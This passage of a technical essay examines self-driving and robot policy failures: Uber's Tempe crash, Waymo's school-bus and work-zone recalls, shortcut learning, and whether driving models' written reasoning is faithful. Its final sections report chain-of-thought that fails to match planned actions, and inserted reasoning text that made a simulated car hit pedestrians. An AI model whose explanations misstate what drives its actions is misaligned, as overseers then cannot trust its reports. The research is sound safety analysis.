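Robots that carry out action chunks have a form of the same problem, because part of each chunk is out of date by the time the model delivers it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) measures this delay in control steps as $d = \lfloor \delta/\Delta t \rfloor$, where $\delta$ is the time the model needs to generate a chunk and $\Delta t$ is the interval between actions. The paper cites a generation time of 321 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had optimised for speed. On a robot that needs 50 actions a second, that is a delay of 16 actions.

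The robot could stop and wait for each new chunk, but the pauses slow the task and produce movements unlike those in the training data. It could instead compute the next chunk while carrying out the current one, but the two may not match where they meet. If the current chunk takes the gripper over an obstacle and the next takes it under, switching between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the arm into the obstacle.

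The robot is certain to carry out the next $d$ actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, freezes those actions and generates the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. Later actions from the old chunk also influence the new one, with a weight that fades towards zero, so the arm can change course without a jolt. The method works with existing models of a common type without retraining. In tests on six real two-armed tasks, including lighting a match, it coped with delays of more than 300 milliseconds and completed the same movements 20% faster than when the robot paused between chunks.

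The method removes the jerk but not the delay. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 16 centimetres during 16 frozen actions, whatever the camera records. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that the extra computation also adds some delay, and instead trains the policy in advance to handle delay.

### Errors that last and errors that flicker

A planner acts on a sequence of frames, so the pattern of missed detections matters as well as their number. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes dangerous errors as patterns over a stretch of driving, for example misses within 20 metres of the car in at least 30% of frames. A tracker can fill in scattered misses, but it can't make up for a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame for two seconds.

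Some perception errors last many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system tracked a non-existent object for 19 seconds and another missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16. For each miss, the researchers calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any point. For each phantom object, they multiply its duration by the average braking it would call for, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. For the 19-second phantom, the loss was 26 km/h.

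Counting errors by their effect on driving can change which system looks better. On nuScenes, one lidar system produced about 36,000 phantom cars and another about 40,000, but the first system's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more needless braking. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a serious event. The number above the thresholds probably still overstates the danger, because their filter for possible collisions uses no lane information. About 90% of the missed cars that the filter rated critical on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path.

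Flicker is harmful because it delays the tracker's report of a real object. To suppress phantoms, engineers often make the tracker wait for several detections before it reports an object. In Schreier and colleagues' simulated car, the planner received only objects tracked for four frames in a row. At ten frames a second, the fourth detection comes 0.3 seconds after the first. By the formula above, that delay leaves the car moving at 18 mph at the point where it should have stopped. If the detector finds a distant pedestrian in only half the frames, at random, and the tracker tolerates no gaps, getting four detections in a row takes 30 frames on average, or three seconds. Real trackers usually allow some gaps, but that requires rules for deciding whether a reappearing object is the same one.

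### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. On the assumptions above, it needed 42 metres to stop.

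Over the next few seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept discarding the positions that showed she was walking steadily across the road. It treated an "other" object as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane. Uber's design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

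The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit her at 39 mph.

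The operator had been looking at her phone, and Uber kept the car maker's emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. A test that measured only whether the sensors detected an object would have counted much of this sequence as a success.

### The cost of braking for nothing

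The worry behind Uber's delay was reasonable, even though the remedy was terrible. Let $F$ be the harm done by a needless emergency stop, $M$ the harm of failing to brake for a real person, and $p$ the probability that the person is real. Braking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If $M$ is 10,000 times $F$, the car should brake when the probability that a person is there reaches one in 10,000. But a detector's confidence score often isn't a reliable probability, and at ten frames a second the software makes this decision 36,000 times an hour. A false alarm in one frame in 10,000 would mean three or four emergency stops every hour. Waiting for more frames reduces false alarms but delays braking when the person is real. A gentler response, such as easing off while the next frames arrive, lowers $F$ and lets the car act on weaker evidence.

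The largest public record of false alarms comes from Tesla drivers. In February 2022 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed suddenly with cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature engaged. The inquiry covered 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and closed on 29 June 2026. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026) counts about 25,900 incidents. Typically a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver usually pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA identified no collisions and called the demonstrated hazard low, but added that it had not ruled out a defect.

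After software updates in early 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also says some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the company's removal of radar in mid-2021. That counts against Musk's view that radar mainly adds noise, although the timing alone doesn't show what caused the braking.

No collisions occurred, but the cars had drivers who could cancel the braking within a second or two. The developer of a robotaxi can't assume the same rate of false alarms would be equally harmless.

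### Objects that no sensor can detect yet

So far the object has always been within view of the sensors. A child behind a parked van is not, and a perfect detector would correctly report nothing there. The car can only allow for the possibility that someone will appear. If a person could step out at a distance $s$ ahead, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2as}$$

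which, with the same braking and reaction time as before, is 16 mph for a gap 8 metres ahead and 12 mph for one 5 metres ahead. As the car draws level with the gap, the safe speed falls to zero. No car could keep to this rule along a street of parked cars, so a planner has to judge how likely it is that someone will appear, and slow down more outside a school than on an empty street at night.

Some planners do this by placing imaginary road users in the hidden areas. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use a similar idea to decide which parts of an image deserve a closer look. If $\pi(S)$ is the planner's action for a list of objects $S$, they search for every position $x$ at which one added object $o_x$ would change it:

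$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

The system examined mainly those areas at high resolution. It used about a quarter of the pixels and chose the same action as a full high-resolution scan in about 98% of frames. Higher resolution won't reveal a child behind a van, but a planner could use the same search to find which hidden places matter at the vehicle's current speed.

Roadside cameras and lidar can see objects that an obstacle hides from a car. At one German junction, Liao and colleagues found that adding them to a car's camera and lidar raised mean average precision (mAP) from 62 to 71 for objects relevant to the car. But their evaluation left out objects completely hidden from the car's camera, so the result doesn't cover the case where a second viewpoint should help most.

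A Waymo robotaxi faced this situation in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The empty Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still struck her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

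Waymo said its system "immediately detected" the girl and braked to under 6 mph before impact, according to The Star's *Waymo probed after robotaxi struck child near California school* (2026). The company defended the system by comparing it with a model of a fully attentive human driver in the same situation. That comparison covers only the reaction after the girl appeared, not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph beside a queue of cars at school drop-off time.

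Waymo's own figures suggest that, under constant braking, a car that started braking at the same point from just under 16 mph ($\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9$) would have stopped before reaching her, because the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. The calculation is rough because a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out. The limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier.

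NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) concerns whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The agency planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools during drop-off and pick-up, and what it did after the impact. According to its opening document, the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's account, based on video, describes a queue at a stop sign. A driver might reasonably expect children to get out in either case. The NTSB's account, dated 3 March, was preliminary and gave no probable cause.

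## Correct detection, wrong action: evidence from robotaxi recalls

Waymo says its robotaxi in Santa Monica detected the girl as soon as she came into view, so the dispute is mostly about how fast the car should have been going beforehand. In some of Waymo's recalls, the software also correctly detected a stopped school bus or water across the road, but the car then did the wrong thing, so testing the detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

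In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can usually fix them with a software update, often before it files the report. For example, in May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 systems whose software could let a car hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It had already updated them all by 26 December 2024. It is unclear from NHTSA's notice whether the software missed the chains or detected them and treated them as passable.

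Waymo's later filings on school buses, floods and work zones are more informative about what happened between detection and movement, but they are still the company's account of its own mistakes. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" box empty in all three, so any explanation has to come from the description of the defect and the list of events.

### School buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side, drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, concerns 3,067 robotaxis that did not always stay stopped for these buses.

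At first, the cars correctly stopped or began to stop for the school bus. But Waymo had also designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

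The feature for priority vehicles predated the fault, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo attributes the mistaken calculations to that change.

On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the event, which engineers later identified as the first known case. In October they investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to issue a hotfix, a change outside the normal release schedule, and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. By then Waymo had received 12 traffic citations for the behaviour. The new software no longer prioritises getting out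 of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo pointed out in the filing that the car could still detect and avoid people while it drove past a bus. That is only partly reassuring, because a bus can hide a child from the car's sensors.

### How correct rules conflict

Staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible rules. The software needs some way to choose when both seem to apply. Waymo doesn't publish how its planner does this, but a toy planner shows how a change elsewhere can reverse the choice. Suppose that driving past the bus carries a penalty $B$. Staying put carries a penalty $K$ if the car really is blocking a priority vehicle, and the prediction program gives that a probability $q$. The planner drives on when

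$$qK > B$$

Let $B$ be 10 and $K$ be 15. If the old prediction program never gives a probability above 0.1, the expected penalty for staying is at most 1.5, and the car stays. If a new program gives 0.8 in the same situation, the expected penalty for staying rises to 12, and the car goes, although the planner and both penalties are unchanged. Setting $K$ higher than $B$ was always a mistake, but tests of the whole car could not expose it while $q$ stayed low.

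Most stopped buses in recorded traffic are ordinary city buses that will soon pull out, so by predicting that stopped buses will leave, the new program could even be more accurate on average than the old one. Waymo hasn't published the new program's accuracy, but an accuracy score would not have measured the consequences of acting on a wrong prediction.

Replacing one program in a modular pipeline therefore weakens the old evidence about the others. For example, tests of the planner with the old prediction program show how it handles that program's predictions, but a new program produces different ones.

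A strict ranking would make the toy planner less fragile. If the rule about school buses always takes priority, the value of $q$ no longer matters. But strict rankings need exceptions, because a bus can break down with its lights on, or a police officer can wave traffic past it. Each exception is another rule to rank. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and the right order within a pair can depend on the situation. Crossing a solid line is normally wrong, but it may be right if a cyclist has fallen in the lane. If the planner is a trained network, there may be no written ranking to review, and engineers have to infer one from what the car does.

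### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The water was too deep to drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping.

Waymo gives no reason for the choice, but some are plausible. A car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind, and most water on roads is shallow. Cameras and lidar measure the water's surface much better than its depth.

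Slowing down to collect more images makes sense when a car detects a possible pedestrian. But driving closer to flood water may reveal little about its depth, and a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. Slowing down helps only if the car then stops or turns away when the depth is still uncertain.

Waymo's interim remedy did not change this driving decision. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This was much quicker than the school-bus hotfix, which took 18 days from the decision to full installation, but it works only where Waymo can anticipate the water. A burst main on a dry day would be hard to anticipate from weather data. NHTSA marked its acknowledgement of the recall "Remedy Not Supplied"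 and requires an amended report once Waymo has a permanent fix.

### Closed freeway lanes

The work-zone recalls are a more mixed case, because some of the cars failed to recognise what was in front of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway construction. Waymo reports that the cars did not recognise the signs, a failure that a good perception test should catch.

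Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. This time Waymo said the software may have wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the closure, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. An outsider can't tell how many of the seven cars detected the closure and entered anyway.

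Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. A closed lane has no traffic in it, so if a lorry ahead brakes hard, the emptiest space nearby may be on the far side of the cones. A planner that penalises getting close to the lorry much more than crossing a line of cones will steer into that space. The workers and machinery may be several hundred metres further on, beyond the stretch of road that the planner evaluates.

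The number of cars also matters because Waymo's cars share software. A road closure that confuses one of them is likely to confuse others, whereas a human driver who misreads a line of cones makes an individual mistake.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes a May ride in which a car drove a couple through a work zone at speed while police pursued it. Waymo's remedy was an update that improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones and how they recognise the zones, ranked the zones above other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

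The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told Rivers's publication that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV cited three such entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and an attempt to get past a police car. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide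 on 18 November. The next day it filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy when it filed, and its cars are staying off freeways in the meantime.

### Police officers who direct traffic

The police car in California was carrying out what the highway patrol calls a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that an officer turns on the patrol car's lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while crews clear debris. The Waymo moved onto the shoulder to overtake the patrol car, and the officer blocked it.

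It isn't public whether the software recognised the patrol car. Even if it had drawn a perfect box around the car, with the right label, position and speed, that output wouldn't have included the meaning of the weaving, and a planner could have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. Human drivers may not know the manoeuvre either. Hogan had never heard of it when he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

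Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, about junctions where an officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers's publication describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

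When a van blocks the car's view of an officer, the planner has to keep acting on the officer's last instruction without new evidence for it. If the planner drops the instruction after two seconds, the car may drive into cross traffic, but if it never drops it, the car may still be waiting after the officer has left. Hogan also raises the case of a bystander who waves a car through a red light, where the software would have to decide whose signals count. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed this recall.

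### Cruise and Avride

Other companies' cars have made comparable mistakes. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Pulling over is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe state a system falls back to when something goes wrong. After a scrape with another car, it is usually the right thing to do. Here the software applied that reasonable rule to a badly mistaken account of events, so a perception error was part of the cause, unlike in the school-bus recall. Even without better perception, a rule against moving off after a collision while a nearby pedestrian is unaccounted for would probably have kept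 the car still. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26003, of the automated driving system made by Avride, a start-up that works with Uber. The Machine Record, a register of incidents, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow down for slow or stopped ones, and hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA suggested that the cars might be too assertive and not competent enough, while Avride said its rate of incidents per mile had fallen steadily.

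In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or leaving a safe distance. The public record doesn't show whether the fault was in planning, where a car detects another vehicle but cuts in front of it anyway, or in perception, where it never detects the vehicle. The Avride crashes are therefore good evidence that unsafe manoeuvres aren't unique to Waymo, but weaker evidence about where the faults lie.

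### What a validated fix had shown

Waymo said it installed its school-bus hotfix after "successful validation", but the filing does not describe that validation. Developers often run new software on recorded encounters, vary those encounters in simulation and try some on a test track. If Waymo did this, it could have shown that the mechanism its engineers had found no longer made the car move off in the situations they tried.

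Tests that began with the car behind a stopped school bus would not cover other ways of passing it illegally. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's original inquiry, PE25013, a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed it. Tests can also be too short. If a simulated encounter ends once the car has stopped, the car passes the test even if it would have started moving again three seconds later.

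A test can also miss a remaining fault by chance. If the corrected software still drives past one signalling bus in every 1,000, a test of 200 encounters has about an 82% chance of showing no violation.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The article also reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents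 It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on NHTSA's opening document.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though the agency says most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following nine months of school term, 60% would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has kept the real total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly. Even if the rate fell, cars still passed school buses after the fix, though these later incidents may have had other causes.

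Waymo's reply also has gaps. Part of the period since March was summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. Bot Mutiny found that NHTSA's summary listed eight citations from the Austin district, which had documented 19 violations, and could not explain the difference.

Comparing the number of violations per encounter with a signalling bus before and after each software release would settle much of this. Waymo is well placed to calculate these rates because its cars detect most of the buses, so it should have a good record of the encounters.

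The freeway remedy raises similar doubts. Waymo's cars entered work zones 13 times over 38 days in the spring. A June update was supposed to make them recognise work zones and rank them correctly, but they entered work zones 11 times over 40 days in the autumn. The rate per mile may have fallen a good deal, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, but its freeway mileage in the two periods isn't public. Still, whatever tests the update passed did not establish that the cars would stay out of closed lanes.

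### Violations without collisions

Waymo reported no collisions connected to the school-bus recall or the November recall over closed lanes. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports none in the spring's 13 freeway incidents either. The hand-signal recall, however, followed a collision. Waymo also argues that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true across the fleet even if the cars handle work zones badly.

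The absence of collisions in closed lanes is weak evidence of safety. Even if 24 independent entries produce no collision, the chance of one could still be as high as 12% per entry, at the 95% confidence level. These entries provide even less evidence because they were not independent: seven happened on one day. The outcome also depended on where the workers happened to be standing. California's regulator acted because the entries kept recurring, without waiting for a crash.

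Violations are useful for finding faults because they are more common than crashes. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault within weeks because the company's cars had started passing buses more often. The engineers would have had nothing to investigate if they had counted only collisions.

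## One network from images to actions: shortcuts and unreliable explanations

Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a change in how its software predicts what other road users intend. Engineers can diagnose a fault this way when detection, prediction and planning leave separate records. If a car with a pure end-to-end model wrongly drives past a school bus, the log contains the images, the path and many intermediate numbers with no agreed meaning.

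### What engineers lose without a list of objects

Suppose a car fails to brake for the woman at the crossing. In a modular pipeline whose planner never brakes for someone missing from its list, the probability of this failure has two parts:

$$P(\text{no braking}) = P(\text{missed}) + P(\text{detected})\,P(\text{no braking}\mid\text{detected})$$

When perception and planning are separate, engineers can measure each part, set a limit for it and assign it to a different team. They can also test the planner on millions of invented object lists without producing any images. With an end-to-end model, they can measure only overall performance. The network has no separate list of detected pedestrians, so engineers can't apply requirements such as "detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres" or "brake for every detected pedestrian" to its parts. They have to set requirements for the whole car,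 which testers can check only with realistic sensor data.

End-to-end models are also harder to repair. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that the source of an error in these models is often difficult to identify. When engineers can't tell whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her but didn't respond, they usually add examples of the whole situation and retrain, which may alter behaviour in other situations. Researchers can sometimes read "pedestrian ahead" from a network's internal numbers, but that doesn't show that the network uses the information when it brakes.

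### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also produce the right action based on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. When the network drives by itself, the indicator comes on only after it brakes, so nothing triggers the braking. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to rely on cues from the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives well.

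Tests on recorded driving don't expose the mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. The rule "brake if the indicator was on in the previous image" is wrong for two images out of 600, one when braking starts and one when it ends. The rule is therefore 99.7% accurate, and it will be just as accurate on new recordings, because a human is braking in those too.

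De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, a network given its last move predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but played worse. They also cite other researchers' driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them, but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, so the ratio of collisions is rough.

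Their remedy was to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find which inputs it should use by running it with different subsets or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings, because recordings can't always distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

The problem has several common forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat their previous action. In the related inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some researchers reject the causal account and blame the feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs, but it still calls the problem a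 persistent hazard. Each form has needed either its own fix or a general but labor-intensive one, in which an expert corrects the policy as it runs.

### Robot policies that ignore the instruction

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, shows how a model can score highly by using a shortcut. Its test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes in where objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings. It tested OpenVLA, an open research model, and π0 and π0.5, earlier models from Physical Intelligence, with 50 attempts per task.

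All three models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks, but success fell to zero under several of the changes. When the researchers moved an object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0 reached for its old position and failed. π0.5 handled shifts of up to about 0.4 units, and still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after objects moved. The models could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

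Zhou and colleagues also told a robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the can. When they removed the bottle altogether, it grasped at the empty space where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". These individual demonstrations don't show how often the behaviour occurs, but they cast doubt on tests that only reword instructions, since a policy that ignores its instruction will pass them.

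*APT* (2026) explains why training can favour such a policy. Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, and let $H$ measure uncertainty. Then

$$0 \le H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The middle term is the most that reading the instruction can improve the prediction of the action. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a kitchen scene appears with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, that limit is 0.08 bits. If the two are equally common, it is 1 bit. In the first case, a policy that uses only the image does almost as well in training as one that also uses the instruction, and *APT* argues that training tends towards the image-only policy because it is simpler. The inequality is exact, but this claim about training is plausible rather than proven.

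Experiments fit this account. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), models given a new instruction in a familiar scene often grasped the object from the task they had trained on.

A model can also respond to words without understanding them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 on scenes that recombined colours and positions. The model chose correctly in 100% of cases when the instruction named a position, but in 5% when it named a colour. Guessing would give 50%. The model had learned to respond to the word "red" by moving down, wherever the red object was.

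More varied training data should weaken these shortcuts, because it would pair the same scene with many different instructions. Testers still have to make the changes that would expose any remaining shortcuts.

### Driving answers without a picture

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they act, a practice called chain of thought. The text might restore part of what engineers lost when the object list was removed. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model of this type, lists safety checks during operation and readable reasons for decisions among the benefits.

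For that to work, the text must depend on what the cameras show. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about traffic scenes. They gave 12 vision-language models clean images, images with any of 15 kinds of damage, or no usable image. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Human participants scored 93.3% with clean images.

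The questions gave clues, such as which camera had recorded an object and where it appeared in the picture. In the original data, "going straight" was also the correct answer to about 79% of questions about the car's own movement, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them. Automatic scoring also gave high marks to fluent explanations that had no basis in the image.

Not every model behaved this way. The largest version of Qwen2-VL saw its score fall from 60.0% to 23.5% without images, as expected of a model that uses them. DriveBench also tested older models on answering questions, and most were not built to drive. It is therefore weak evidence of how often current driving models invent their reasons, but stronger evidence that a test can easily miss the problem. When the researchers mentioned the image damage in the question, several models began responding that they couldn't tell.

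### Rewarding agreement between words and movement

Even an accurate description may not match the path the model then plans. NVIDIA's researchers tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. Their software converts each planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended action from the written reasoning. The reward is 1 if the actions match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or the software can't interpret the text.

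The table gives results for a small version of the model. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5, and path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
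| Plus a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding good reasoning alone improved the explanations but made them match the driving less closely. Anyone judging the model only by its text would have seen a large improvement. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving corrected the mismatch, but the rate of close encounters fell substantially only when the researchers rewarded safety directly.

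An agreement score also can't show that the text influenced the path. A model might produce the text and the path independently from the same image, or learn to write text that suits a path it would have chosen anyway.

### What happens when someone edits the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's text influences its actions by replacing the text while keeping the images the same. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with ORION, a research model, in the CARLA driving simulator. ORION had looked trustworthy because its words and movements agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene. The test showed that the text affected the driving, but apparently not through its meaning. Inserting one piece of ORION's own reasoning throughout a drive shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps, and inserting the same words in random order did so at 81.4%. Repeating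 the single word "depicts" had an even stronger effect.

Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded to the meaning of its reasoning text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian made the car travel 14.9 metres less over 5.9 seconds. The researchers then put an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the way was clear. The car had stopped every time with its own reasoning, but with the inserted text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits because images from the CARLA simulator differ from the model's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text.

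The text is a poor guide to why the car moved unless it controls the car, in which case a false sentence can cause a crash. A developer who wants readable reasons therefore also needs a way to detect false ones before the car acts on them.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built software that detects probable errors in the reasoning as the model writes it and steers the text towards a better version. With Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could have been due to chance.

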